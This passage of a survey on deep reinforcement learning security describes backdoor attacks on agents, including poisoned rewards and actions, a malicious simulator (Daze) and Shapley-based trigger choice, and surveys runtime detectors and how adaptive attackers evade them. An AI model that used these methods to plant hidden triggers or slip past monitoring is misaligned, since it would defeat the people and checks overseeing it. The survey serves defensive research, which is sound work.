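| Q*bert | 0.3% | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 100% | 11.3% | 13.5% |
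| Frogger | 0.3% | 100% | 0% | 4.4% |
| CAGE-2 | 1% | 93.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Highway Merge | 10% | 61.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

Without the altered actions, Q-Incept's success on CAGE-2 stayed below 5%. Breakout is easy to poison, probably because a player can stand still for many steps without losing anything. Highway Merge is hard to poison because its rewards are never negative, which limits how much the attacker can penalize the agent for not taking the target action, and because a crash ends the episode.

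Q-Incept's rewards look normal, but its recorded actions are false. The record shows a right turn, while the next image shows that the car went straight. A defender who kept a separate log of the actions sent to the simulator could compare it with the recorded actions.

### A simulator that plants the backdoor

Many simulators never handle rewards. They receive an action and return the next state, and the developer's own code calculates the reward. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, show that someone who supplies such a simulator can still plant a backdoor. Their attack, Daze, occasionally adds the trigger to an observation and then does one of two things:

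- If the agent takes the target action, the simulator doesn't carry it out. It returns the same state without the trigger, and the agent continues as normal.
- If the agent takes any other action, the simulator carries out random actions for the next few steps, whatever the agent chooses. It marks these observations so that the agent can tell them from normal ones.

Random actions are worse than sensible ones in almost any useful task, so an agent that ignores the trigger earns less reward under the developer's own reward function. An optimal learner therefore takes the target action whenever the trigger appears. Once it always does so, it never experiences the random steps, and every normal state leads to the same states as it would in an unmodified simulator, so the best normal behaviour is unchanged. The agent also never learns that the target action is dangerous, because the simulator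 never carries it out in a triggered state.

In three MuJoCo tasks with a poisoning rate of 1%, Daze succeeded in 92% to 99% of triggered states, meaning that every motor command was within 0.2 of the target. SleeperNets and TrojDRL succeeded in at most 66%, but Rathbun and colleagues had to adapt both to continuous actions themselves. In four Atari games, Daze reached at least 97.6%, close to the rates of attacks with full access to the rewards.

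The trigger in the MuJoCo tasks was an extra number added to the agent's input, which a real sensor wouldn't provide. Two other tasks used depth-camera images, and in simulation Daze succeeded in 92% and 93% of triggered states. When the trained agents ran on real robots with the trigger present, one drove into another robot at an intersection, and a second turned sharply, crashed and dropped the ball it was carrying. These were demonstrations, so the TurtleBot3 trials described earlier are better evidence of how reliable a physical trigger can be.

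Rathbun and colleagues recommend open-source or in-house simulators because developers can inspect the code. A developer could also run the same actions in a second simulator and compare the results. This check would be harder with simulators that deliberately vary their physics to prepare robots for the real world, since the random steps could pass for ordinary variation.

### Choosing the trigger with Shapley values

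The attacks so far mostly use a trigger chosen by hand. *TooBadRL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses an explanation method to choose it. Its agents mostly receive a short list of numbers, such as joint angles and speeds, and the attacker uses the method to find which number most influences the agent's action.

The Shapley value, from game theory, divides a team's winnings among its members according to what each one adds. Here the members are the D inputs and the winnings are the policy's output f. The share of input j is

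φⱼ = Σ_S [ |S|! (D − |S| − 1)! / D! ] × [ f(S with j) − f(S) ]

where S runs over every group of inputs that excludes j. Inputs outside the group take their average values. Suppose an agent has two inputs, position and speed, and f is the probability of moving left:

| Inputs with their true values | f |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 |
| Position only | 0.5 |
| Speed only | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.9 |

Position adds 0.3 on its own and 0.6 when speed is already known, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.45. Speed adds 0.1 on its own and 0.4 when position is already known, so its Shapley value is 0.25. The attacker would therefore put the trigger in the position reading.

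The number of groups doubles with each additional input, so TooBadRL estimates the shares from a sample of groups. It averages the size of each input's share over many states and picks the input with the largest average. It then uses the policy's gradient to find which value of that input pushes the agent hardest towards the target action. The attacker plants the trigger only after the agent's normal performance has stopped improving, because starting earlier can prevent the agent from learning its task.

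The choice of input made a large difference to the paper's score, which is the harmonic mean of attack success and normal performance and has a maximum of 1. In tasks with many inputs, such as Hopper, a randomly chosen input could score below 0.2, while the top-ranked one scored 0.98. Altering every input in Hopper scored 0.97, so the attacker gained nothing from a larger trigger. The input's value also mattered, with the midpoint of its range scoring only 0.73 in Hopper and a random value scoring 0.16.

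TooBadRL had a higher combined score than earlier attacks in all nine tasks, averaged over three training algorithms, but its lead over the best of them was large only in Hopper (0.82 against 0.62) and was less than 0.005 in three tasks. The paper's introduction presents combined scores from the smaller experiments, 0.97 to 0.999 for four tasks, as attack success rates. In the main comparison, the attack success rates for those tasks range from 0.90 to 0.98.

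A developer can calculate the same ranking to decide which sensor to protect first.

### Removing the trigger or the backdoor

State sanitisation, a defence Bharti and colleagues proposed in 2022, cleans each observation before the agent sees it. It finds the patterns that account for most of the variation in clean observations, then rebuilds every new observation from those patterns alone. A patch that never occurs in clean images should mostly disappear.

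In Q*bert, this defence reduced Q-Incept's success to 18% without hurting the agent's play. But sanitising an image leaves a visible smudge where the patch was. Rathbun and colleagues used the same procedure to produce the smudge and trained the agent to respond to it. At deployment, the attacker shows the original patch, and the defence turns it into the trigger. No setting of the defence stopped this attack without ruining normal play. Against TooBadRL, sanitisation lowered the combined score by less than 6%.

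Other defences, including PolicyCleanse, BIRD and SHINE, try to identify the trigger and retrain the agent to ignore it. Their success depends on finding the right trigger. Neural Cleanse, a search method designed for image classifiers, found none of TooBadRL's triggers in four tasks. Ordinary retraining without the trigger may not help much, because the agent never produces the response it needs to unlearn.

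These defences also have practical limits. *PolicyGuard* points out that BIRD needs the agent's value network and that SHINE needs a complete episode before it can identify the triggered steps. An attacker who supplies the whole agent can also hard-code the backdoor, using a program that switches to a separate harmful policy when the trigger appears. Retraining the normal policy would not change the harmful one.

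### Flagging triggered steps by uncertainty

*PolicyGuard* looks for the backdoor's effects while the agent is running, using only the agent's observations and actions. The defender first records 20,000 episodes in a clean environment and fits a reward predictor like EDGE's to them. The detector then uses the uncertainty of the predictor's Gaussian process rather than the predicted reward.

A Gaussian process is uncertain about anything unlike its data. In the simplest case, with one noise-free example at distance d and a length scale ℓ, the uncertainty is

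1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²)

This is 0.22 at a distance of half a length scale and 0.98 at two length scales. Normal steps score low because they lie close to many recorded steps. Steps with an unfamiliar patch, or with a strange action after a familiar observation, lie further away and score higher. *PolicyGuard* includes a proof that triggered steps score higher on average, but the proof assumes that these steps lie further from the clean data, which is most of what it needs to show.

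The model takes whole episodes as input, but a running agent's episode is unfinished. The detector therefore completes it with endings from recorded episodes, calculates the uncertainty of the current step in each completed version, and averages the middle half of the results.

The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen triggered step scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would give 0.5.

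| Attack | Game | Score |
|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL | Pong | 0.857 |
| TrojDRL | Breakout | 0.869 |
| TrojDRL | Space Invaders | 0.842 |
| BackdooRL | Run-To-Goal, ants | 0.766 |
| BackdooRL | Run-To-Goal, humans | 0.895 |
| BackdooRL | You-Shall-Not-Pass | 0.896 |
| BackdooRL | Humanoid sumo | 0.881 |
| Q-Incept | Pong | 0.843 |
| Q-Incept | Breakout | 0.864 |

STRIP, a detector designed for classifiers, did better against TrojDRL, averaging 0.900, but it needs the agent's action probabilities. Against hard-coded backdoors, STRIP scored 0.482, while *PolicyGuard* averaged 0.868 for patch triggers and 0.878 for triggers based on opponents' moves.

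These scores are too low for a defender to act on every alarm. Against Q-Incept in Pong, the detector caught 75.3% of triggered steps but also flagged 10.1% of steps without a trigger. If one step in a thousand carried a trigger, fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real.

A detector should work better if it waits for several alarms before reacting. It has time to wait because the backdoored agents typically needed at least seven bad steps in a row to fail in Atari games and ten in MuJoCo. If errors at different steps were independent, requiring three alarms in four steps would cut the false positive rate to about 0.4% and still catch 74% of attacks. Neighbouring steps resemble each other, so the real benefit would probably be smaller.

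### An attacker who makes the planted actions look normal

The adaptive test in *PolicyGuard* gives the attacker access to the detector's model. In You-Shall-Not-Pass and the humanoid version of Run-To-Goal, the attacker starts with the victim's normal actions and adds noise until their uncertainty matches the clean level of about 0.035. The attacker then trains the agent to produce these altered actions after a random sequence of moves by the opponent.

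The backdoor didn't work at all at a 20% poisoning rate, which is usual for this attack, and it still failed at 40%. Above 40%, the trigger began to make the agent lose, but the agent's win rate without the trigger also fell significantly. A detector retrained on the new agent also measured uncertainty well above the clean level at the triggered steps, so the working backdoor was no longer hidden.

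This is encouraging, but the attacker's method was quite crude, adjusting the actions first in the hope that they would be harmful. *PolicyGuard* doesn't test a stronger attacker, who could train a harmful policy with a penalty on the detector's score, much as an illusory attack penalises unlikely observations. This training might find a series of ordinary-looking actions that leads to failure.

The detector also needs a clean environment in which to record normal behaviour. A developer whose only simulator contains Daze would need recordings from a different simulator or the real robot.

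## Detecting tampered observations while the agent runs

A defender usually can't see the true state of the world any better than the victim can, so evidence of an observation attack has to come from the observations themselves or from how the agent reacts to them. *PolicyGuard* looks for backdoors this way, and Gleave and colleagues found signs of adversarial policies in a victim's activations. Other detectors look for altered observations directly. Each relies mainly on one signal, such as a predicted frame or the order of the agent's actions, and misses attacks that don't disturb that signal.

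### Comparing each frame with a prediction

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, used a network that predicts the next frame of a game from the last few frames and the agent's actions. (Yen-Chen Lin, the lead author, also led the work on the strategically-timed attack.) At each step, the detector works as follows:

1. Predict the current frame from the earlier frames and actions.
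2. Run the policy on the real frame and on the predicted one.
3. Add up the absolute differences between the two sets of action probabilities.
4. Raise an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold H.

Here are some made-up numbers for Pong:

| Frame given to the policy | Up | Stay | Down | Difference from prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |
| Real, clean | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
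| Real, attacked | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 1.70 |

Comparing the frames pixel by pixel would probably work less well, because a perturbation can be smaller than the predictor's own errors. It still has a large effect on the policy, because the attacker designed it to. The prediction remains usable even if earlier frames were also altered, because the perturbations target the policy and not the predictor.

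Lin and colleagues trained a predictor on a million frames for each of five games: Pong, Seaquest, Freeway, Ms. Pac-Man and Chopper Command. They then attacked DQN agents on half of the steps, changing each pixel by at most 0.003. In all five games, their detector did better than three borrowed from image classification. In examples from three of the games, the difference in action probabilities stayed high through 200 consecutive attacked frames.

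The paper plots precision (the share of alarms that are real) against the share of successful attacks caught, but doesn't report false positive rates. Half of the steps were attacked, so precision is higher than it would be if attacks were rare.

After an alarm, the agent acts on the predicted frame instead of the one it received. This kept scores high even when the attacker altered a large share of the steps, whereas taking a random action after each alarm did not. The method needs a good predictor, and in Pong the detector improved as the predictor did. Lin and colleagues expect it to suit games and controlled indoor robotics better than open settings, where the next image is much harder to predict.

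Lin and colleagues didn't test an attacker who knows about the detector, but they describe two things such an attacker could try. The attacker could start early and corrupt the frames that the predictor uses, which means altering more steps. Or the attacker could find a perturbation that the predictor reproduces, so that the policy makes the same mistake on the real and predicted frames. Lin and colleagues knew of no predictor that would do this, though a predictor may nearly reproduce a perturbation that never changes.

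### One pattern for every frame

A universal perturbation is a fixed pattern that an attacker computes in advance and adds to every frame. Tekgul and colleagues adapted the idea from image classifiers because most attacks on agents are hard to carry out live. Searching for the best perturbation can take longer than the 16 milliseconds or so between frames. The fast gradient sign method is quick enough, but it perturbs the whole stack of four frames, three of which are already in the agent's memory.

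Their method works like this:

1. Record one episode and copy the victim's network.
2. Keep the critical steps, here those at which the victim's softmaxed Q-values differ from each other more than usual.
3. Start with a blank pattern. For each recorded state in which the pattern doesn't yet change the victim's action, find the smallest addition that does. Add it, then limit every pixel to the perturbation budget.
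4. Repeat until the pattern changes the action in 95% of the recorded states.

One version uses a separate pattern for each of the four frames in the stack, and another uses the same pattern for all four. A third, simpler version averages the gradient over many recorded states and keeps only its sign. Against a Pong DQN, computing the pattern took between 5 and 138 seconds, and adding it to a frame took 0.027 milliseconds. With a budget of 0.01, all three versions reduced every agent they attacked in Pong, Breakout and Freeway to its worst performance, except a PPO agent playing Freeway.

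The attacker alters each frame once, as it arrives, so the agent's copies of that frame all match. Comparing them would therefore not reveal the tampering.

Tekgul and colleagues built their own version of visual foresight and tested it against these patterns. They also tested agents hardened by training with Zhang and colleagues' penalty at a budget of 1/255 (about 0.004). The table gives average scores in Pong.

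| Attack | No defence, budget 0.01 | Visual foresight, 0.01 | Hardened agent, 0.01 | Visual foresight, 0.02 | Hardened agent, 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | −21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | −14.6 |
| Universal, four patterns | −21.0 | 0.7 | 21.0 | 9.4 | −20.6 |
| Universal, one pattern | −19.8 | 0.4 | 21.0 | 5.3 | −20.6 |
| Universal, averaged gradient | −21.0 | −21.0 | 21.0 | −20.5 | −21.0 |

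Visual foresight fully restored the agent's score against the attack it was built for, but not against any of the universal ones. This is probably partly because a pattern present in every past frame carries over into the predicted frame, but there must be other causes too, since the three patterns gave very different results. The hardened agent, by contrast, was unaffected by every pattern at 0.01 but lost almost every point at 0.02.

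Visual foresight also has a small cost when there is no attack. In Freeway, it lowered the score from 34 to 32.

A defender could detect a fixed pattern in Pong by comparing the background pixels with a stored clean copy, since most of the screen is a plain background that never changes. Tekgul and colleagues didn't test this. On a real camera, changes in lighting would hide a pattern this faint.

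### Unusual sequences of actions

Tekgul and colleagues' detector checks the order of the victim's actions, so making the tampered observations look normal doesn't help the attacker evade it. The detector learns the normal order from 12 clean games and uses another 24 to set a threshold. In Pong, the threshold is the highest KL divergence between any of those 24 games and the normal order. During play, the detector keeps a running estimate of the order of actions in the current game and raises an alarm if its divergence from the normal order is above the threshold for most of a set window.

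The estimate is unreliable at first, so in Pong the detector ignores the first 400 steps and then uses a window of 200. The earliest possible alarm comes after more than half a minute of play. This is soon enough in Pong, where the detector caught every attack, but often too late in Breakout, where an attacked game can end after 112 steps. Tekgul and colleagues shortened the wait in Breakout, but this caused more false alarms. For one Breakout agent, the detector caught every game under four of the five attacks, but only 70% of its alarms came from attacked games. If the test used equal numbers of clean and attacked games, the detector flagged about 43% of the clean ones. Against the averaged-gradient pattern, it caught only 20% of attacked games.

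An attack that alters few steps can leave too little evidence. Suppose an agent normally follows "up" with another "up" 80% of the time, and with "stay" or "down" 10% of the time each. An attacker forces "down" on some share of those steps:

| Share of steps forced | How often "down" follows "up" | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 0.63 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.037 |
| 1% | 10.9% | 0.0004 |

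Over 400 such steps, chance produces an average divergence of about 0.0025. The 10% attack produces a divergence well above this, but the 1% attack can't be distinguished from chance. At low attack rates, the divergence shrinks with the square of the rate, so halving the number of altered steps cuts it to a quarter. Four well-timed alterations in 400 steps could still make a Pong agent lose a rally or two.

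Tekgul and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say they designed the detector for attacks that continue throughout an episode. They also exclude attackers who lure the victim to a chosen state with a few well-placed changes.

### Transitions that the environment wouldn't produce

A model of the environment's dynamics can expose a single false observation. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2023) trains five neural networks to predict the next state from the current state and action. For every number in the state, each network outputs a bell curve whose width represents how random the outcome is. The networks start with different weights and learn from different samples of the data, so their predictions tend to differ where data are scarce.

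To score a transition, the detector draws 200 guesses from each network and keeps the one closest to what happened:

score = min over all 1,000 guesses ŝ of (1/n) Σᵢ (ŝᵢ − sᵢ)²

Here s is the observed next state and n is how many numbers it contains. Because the score takes the minimum, a transition counts as normal if any one network predicts it well. Haider and colleagues found that the minimum worked better than the average, median or maximum. Using the disagreement between the networks as the score did much worse, probably because the networks often made the same confident mistake.

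The earlier CartPole example shows why this catches sequences that a single-frame test misses. The cart is rolling right at 0.01 metres per step, and the attacker replaces one reading, 0.12, with −0.09. The dynamics model predicts about 0.12, which differs from the false reading by 0.21 metres. At the next step, the model starts from the false reading and predicts −0.08, but the true reading is 0.13, so the same false observation produces a second error of 0.21 metres.

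Haider and colleagues tested the detector on physical disturbances, such as heavier limbs, weaker motors and an outside push, rather than attacks. The table gives the chance that the detector scores a disturbed step higher than a normal one. Random guessing would give 0.5.

| Task | Severe disturbance | Best other detector, severe | 1% disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
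| HalfCheetah | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Pusher | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Reacher | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.47 |

They accept that the detector misses small disturbances, because those hardly affect the agent's reward. This is reasonable for accidental disturbances but not for attacks, since an attacker chooses small changes for the harm they do.

They also tested their detector on sensor faults from a benchmark in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021), which presents a different detector that uses a recurrent network to predict each observation from earlier ones. The tested detector caught random noise easily, scoring at least 0.99 in all seven tasks. A slowly drifting sensor was much harder to detect, with scores of 0.57 in CartPole and 0.65 in HalfCheetah, because the reading changes so little from one step to the next. An attacker could copy this drift by gradually moving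 the false readings away from the true ones.

Setting the alarm threshold is hard without examples of attacks. Haider and colleagues tried using the highest score on clean validation data. This worked fairly well in three tasks, but the threshold was too high in HalfCheetah, whose longer episodes gave more chances for a single unusually high score. The average clean score worked better there, although it flags every clean step that scores above average. They report no false positive rates for either threshold.

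Illusory attacks are designed to evade detectors that check observations against predicted dynamics. Franzmeyer and colleagues used one such detector, and it flagged episodes with these attacks about as rarely as clean episodes.

### Detectors and tests since 2025

Several recent papers try to make dynamics detectors more reliable. Except for *PolicyGuard* and its adaptive test, the work described here mostly concerns faults and changed conditions rather than deliberate attacks.

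*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) addresses how to set the detection threshold. According to Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, it combines a learned transition model with guarantees similar to those of conformal prediction, which sets the threshold by ranking clean scores. If there are 999 clean scores and the threshold is the tenth highest, a new clean score from the same source has a 1% chance of exceeding it. This controls false alarms but not missed attacks. Steps within an episode also resemble each other, so treating them as interchangeable can invalidate the guarantee.

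*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead compares how well two learned models support a transition with how well they support its reverse. Many physical processes, such as a ball rolling to a stop, run in only one direction, so the comparison could in principle expose real observations shown in the wrong order, even when neighbouring observations look similar.

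Mittag and colleagues improved how detectors are tested rather than the detectors themselves. They ran eight detectors on nine faults in LunarLander, a simulated landing task. The table shows the best detector's result for seven of the faults. The last column gives the share of clean steps flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of faulty steps.

| Fault | Score | Clean steps flagged |
|---|---|---|
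| Noisy sensors | 0.999 | 0% |
| Some readings shuffled in time | 0.999 | 0% |
| Motion exaggerated at every step | 0.927 | 17% |
| Engine stuck on one command | 0.919 | 51% |
| Motion exaggerated gradually | 0.869 | 49% |
| Observations delayed by up to ten steps | 0.697 | 85% |
| Motion exaggerated only when the main engine fires | 0.636 | 88% |

The delayed observations are the most relevant to attacks, because an attacker who replays recent sensor data would leave similar traces. Each observation is genuine and arrives in the right order, so the only sign of the delay is a mismatch with the agent's latest actions. But Mittag and colleagues delayed the observations only in the record, after the agent had finished playing. If the agent had acted on old data, its behaviour would have changed too, and the fault might have been easier to detect.

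The detector by Haider and colleagues had the best average score, 0.874, but it would be hard to use. Catching 95% of faulty steps meant flagging 38% of clean ones on average. When the threshold was instead set to the highest anomaly score on clean data, the detector took an average of 272 steps to raise an alarm, out of the 334 left in the episode when the fault began. A much simpler detector, which tracks statistics such as the average and spread of recent readings, took 49 steps and scored 0.839. CUSUM scored 0.495, no better than guessing, although the performance of this kind of test depends on the quality of the anomaly score it adds up.

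Mittag and colleagues also found a flaw in the common practice of testing detectors by comparing the steps before a fault with those after it. Prediction errors often rise towards the end of an episode anyway, so a detector can seem to work when it is only distinguishing late steps from early ones. One detector scored 0.90 on this comparison but 0.54 when each faulty step was compared with a clean step from the same moment in another episode. The score for Haider and colleagues' detector fell only from 0.935 to 0.874, so most of its performance did not depend on this timing effect.

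### Repairing the observation

*Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2022) pairs a detector with a second network meant to undo the attack. Both are autoencoders, which compress their input and then reconstruct it from the compressed version. They process observations in sequence, so they can use earlier ones.

The detector learns to rebuild normal observations, so it tends to rebuild altered ones badly. It raises an alarm if any number in the rebuilt observation differs from the input by more than a threshold. The second network, the denoiser, then estimates the true observation and passes it to the policy. To train the denoiser, Xiong and colleagues altered recorded observations and taught the network to recover the originals, so they did not need to run the robot under attack, which could have damaged a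 real robot. They left the policy unchanged.

Tests of the defence covered five MuJoCo robots, using agents trained with either the PPO or the TD3 algorithm. The detector flagged at most 5% of clean observations. In Hopper, an adversary trained to do as much harm as possible lowered the TD3 agent's reward to 267 without the defence, but only to 2,814 with it.

The main comparison is with adversarial training. The table gives rewards with no attack and under the worst of four attacks.

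| Task | Adversarial training, no attack | Denoising (PPO), no attack | Adversarial training, worst attack | Denoising (PPO), worst attack | Denoising (TD3), worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,220 | 3,201 | 1,761 | 2,615 | 2,219 |
| Walker2d | 3,819 | 3,980 | 1,430 | 1,393 | 4,005 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,294 | 7,634 | 4,617 | 3,765 | 8,174 |
| Ant | 5,313 | 5,538 | 3,765 | 1,042 | 2,137 |
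| Humanoid | 4,108 | 4,429 | 2,719 | 1,695 | 4,042 |

Xiong and colleagues report that denoising beat adversarial training under the worst attack in five of ten cases. But the adversarially trained agents used PPO, so the fairer comparison is with PPO agents that use denoising, which did better only in Hopper. Denoising has a clearer advantage in normal use, where these agents scored higher in four of the five tasks.

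An attacker who knows about the defence can attack the denoiser and the policy together while keeping the detector's error small. In the worst case, this lowered the defended agent's reward by a further 28%. However, in 23 of the 40 combinations of task, agent and attack, the defended agent did better against the informed attacker than against the uninformed one. An informed attacker can always use the original attack, so these results mean the search for a good attack often failed. A more skilful attacker would probably do more damage than the paper reports.

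### The shape of the loss around a frame

A defender can detect an attack from the policy network itself. In *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023) change the observation slightly and test how the network's confidence changes. They measure confidence with the same loss as the 2017 attack by Huang, Papernot and colleagues, J(s) = −log π(a*|s), where a* is the action the policy prefers in observation s.

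The test nudges s by a small amount η in the direction that raises the loss:

η = ε · sign(∇J) / ‖∇J‖

It then compares the actual loss with a straight-line forecast, keeping a* fixed:

L(s) = J(s + η) − [J(s) + ∇J · η]

If J were a straight line in this direction, L would be zero. A negative L means that the loss curves downward. Suppose the forecast is 0.30. An actual loss of 0.22 gives L = −0.08, which would be typical of a clean frame, and 0.31 gives L = 0.01, which would be typical of an attacked one. (These numbers are made up.)

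Attacked frames differ from clean ones because the attacker searches for an observation that makes a wrong action likely while staying close to the original. If the loss still curved steeply downward where the search stopped, another small step would have improved the attack. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen turn this into a bound. Suppose the attacker minimises the loss J plus a penalty on distance from the original, and the penalty's curvature is at most c. At a minimum, the total curvature can't be negative in any direction, so the curvature of J is at least −c. Clean frames don't come from such a search, and L was usually negative for them.

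The detector records the mean and standard deviation of L over clean play, then flags any frame whose L is too many standard deviations from the mean. This takes one gradient calculation and two runs of the policy network. The table shows the lowest and highest shares of altered frames caught across seven Atari games, at a false positive rate of 1% per frame.

| Attack | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
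| Fast gradient sign method | 99.4% | 100% |
| DeepFool | 86.0% | 99.6% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 71.3% | 98.8% |
| Elastic net | 68.7% | 94.3% |
| Carlini–Wagner, designed to keep L low | 38.1% | 84.9% |

The last row is the most informative. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen added L to the quantity that the attacker minimises and searched over many settings, rejecting any that reduced the attack's effect by more than 10%. Averaged over the seven games, the share of frames caught fell from 86% to 63%. The test still caught at least 86% of the frames from another adaptive method, which had almost completely defeated an older detector for image classifiers.

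These adaptive attacks used up to 30,000 rounds of optimisation, far more than could run between two frames of a live game, so the test is harsher in that respect than most real attacks would be. The 10% limit makes it milder, since some attackers would give up more damage to stay hidden.

An Atari agent makes about 15 decisions a second, so a detector with a 1% false positive rate per frame raises a false alarm about every seven seconds.

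The method assumes that the attacker searched for a perturbation, so it misses genuine frames shown at the wrong time. The network responds to these frames exactly as it would in normal play. A dynamics model is better suited to catching this attack. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) found that changes chosen without any knowledge of the policy could do more harm than optimised perturbations, while looking closer to the original by a measure of perceived similarity. These changes might also escape detection because they don't come from a search against the policy, but this is untested.

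### What the agent can do after an alarm

The right response to an alarm depends on how often the detector is wrong. Replacing the observation with a prediction or a repaired version does little harm when the alarm is false. Xiong and colleagues' defended agents kept at least 91% of their normal reward with false alarms on up to 5% of steps, but a person could not take over from an agent that often.

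Predictions are less useful in a long attack. Visual foresight builds each prediction from recent frames, so if the attacker alters those too, the agent never gets a reliable prediction. If the agent predicts from its own earlier predictions instead, small errors can build up until the predicted game no longer resembles the real one.

An agent can also switch to a policy that it has trained for the attack. *Learning to Cope with Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Havens and colleagues, 2019) studies an agent with two policies and a master policy that chooses between them. The master policy compares the rewards the agent receives with those expected under each policy. In the experiment, the agent must reach the centre of a 21 × 21 grid, and the attacker sometimes shows it a mirror image of its position. An ordinary agent to the left of the goal then moves as if it were on the right, which takes it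 further away. The two-policy agent learns to do the opposite of what the false position suggests, and reaches the goal.

The method worked well when the attack switched on and off only occasionally. When the switches came less than about 250 steps apart, rewards fell and varied more, apparently because the master policy could no longer distinguish the two conditions. The method also needs a trustworthy reward while the agent is running, and it needs training against the attack, so the agent would have no policy for a new kind of distortion.

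The system can hand control to a person or a simpler controller without knowing what the attacker is doing. Haider and colleagues mention a human operator as one possible fallback and stress that detection is of little use without a fallback. But a fallback that reads the same sensors receives the same false data. A separate camera, or a controller that uses only a few protected sensors, would be safer.

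The simplest response to an alarm is to stop, which is enough in some tasks. Tekgul and colleagues let a Pong agent suspend the game when their action detector raised an alarm. The agent lost no games under any of the five attacks, while an agent using only visual foresight lost every game against the averaged-gradient pattern. This result is partly due to how losses are counted, because a suspended game doesn't count as one. A drone can't suspend its flight in the same way, and a car that brakes hard on a motorway creates a new danger.

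An automatic stop also gives attackers a new way to disrupt the agent. Someone who only wants to interrupt a delivery robot can use a crude attack that is certain to set off the alarm instead of a stealthy one. A defender could limit this by using repaired observations after the first few alarms and stopping the robot only if the alarms continue.

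## How much damage an attacker can do before being detected

Even a late alarm limits the harm, but an attacker can usually delay it by doing less harm at each step. Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel of Markov Decision Processes*, analysed this trade-off for an attacker who overwrites a victim's actions. The victim sees the true state of the system but not the substituted action. It also calculates its reward from the action it meant to take, so the reward doesn't reveal the attack. The victim can detect the attack only from slight differences in how the system responds to its commands.

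### Evidence per step

Let P(s′|s,a) be the normal chance of reaching state s′ after the victim chooses action a, and P*(s′|s,a) the same chance under attack. The information rate is

I = average of KL(P*‖P)

over the states and actions that occur during the attack. It measures how many nats of evidence each step gives a defender who knows both distributions.

If T is the average number of steps between false alarms, then for large T no detector can have a worst-case average delay much below

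ln(T) / I

CUSUM comes close to this limit if the defender knows what the attack looks like. With one false alarm per million steps and I = 0.01, the delay is about 1,380 steps. Accepting a false alarm every thousand steps only halves the delay, to about 690 steps.

This formula has an awkward consequence for defenders. In the earlier sensor example, shifting a reading by δ standard deviations gives δ²/2 nats per step. If an attack's harm per step is proportional to δ, and the defender allows one false alarm per million steps, the totals are:

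| Shift δ | Harm per step | Steps before the alarm | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 28 | 28 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2,763 | 276 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 276,310 | 2,763 |

The weakest of the three attacks does the most total harm if the system runs long enough. In an episode of 1,000 steps, the middle attack does the most harm, 100 units, and the episode probably ends before the alarm goes off. Some controllers correct small errors so well that the harm per step is proportional to δ². Against these controllers, all three attacks would do the same total harm before detection.

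For any chosen level of harm, Russo and Proutiere find an attack that leaves as little evidence as possible by solving a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the goal and the limits are all weighted sums. They minimise an upper bound on I because I itself is hard to optimise. A developer can run the same calculation on several policies and prefer the one that forces an attacker to leave more evidence. The calculation requires a full model of the system, so it suits small, well-understood systems better than a robot with a camera.

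The best attacks in this analysis are usually randomized. An attacker who intervenes on a random half of the steps does roughly half as much harm as one who intervenes on every step, but leaves less than half as much evidence, because the defender can't tell which steps to examine.

Russo and Proutiere compared two attackers on a standard inventory problem, in which the victim orders stock without knowing future demand. One attacker could change each order by at most three units, while the other could change orders by any amount but had to keep the information rate below 0.21 nats per step. Both lowered the victim's reward by a similar amount, but CUSUM took about three times as long to detect the second.

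This attack, like a perfect illusory attack, depends on the victim not being able to predict exactly what it will observe. The detector in the inventory test also knew the attacker's strategy, so a real defender would probably take longer to detect the attack.

### One dishonest robot in a survey team

Anand and Pappas measure the attacker's exposure in alarms raised instead of nats. Their robots measure every cell of a grid and share the results with their neighbours in a communication network. Each robot can make a limited number of measurements, and checking a neighbour's reading uses one. If two readings of a cell agree to within 2.77σ, where σ is the measurement noise, the map uses their average. If they disagree, the map drops the cell. Readings that no other robot checks are added to the map directly.

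One robot reports false readings. It knows the alarm settings but can't predict which of its readings the others will check. The defenders run the two tests described earlier, a test on each pair of readings and a CUSUM test on each neighbour. An attack counts as stealthy if it causes at most ε more alarms of either type, on average, than an honest robot would.

Almost everything then depends on q, the chance that a neighbour checks a given reading. Suppose each neighbour j makes sⱼ checks while the reading is waiting and picks each time at random from at most Eⱼ unchecked readings. Then

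q ≥ 1 − Πⱼ (1 − 1/Eⱼ)^sⱼ

With two neighbours, each with five checks and ten readings to choose from, q is at least 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. This figure rises if the liar has more neighbours. It falls if those neighbours have many neighbours of their own, because the same number of checks is spread over more readings.

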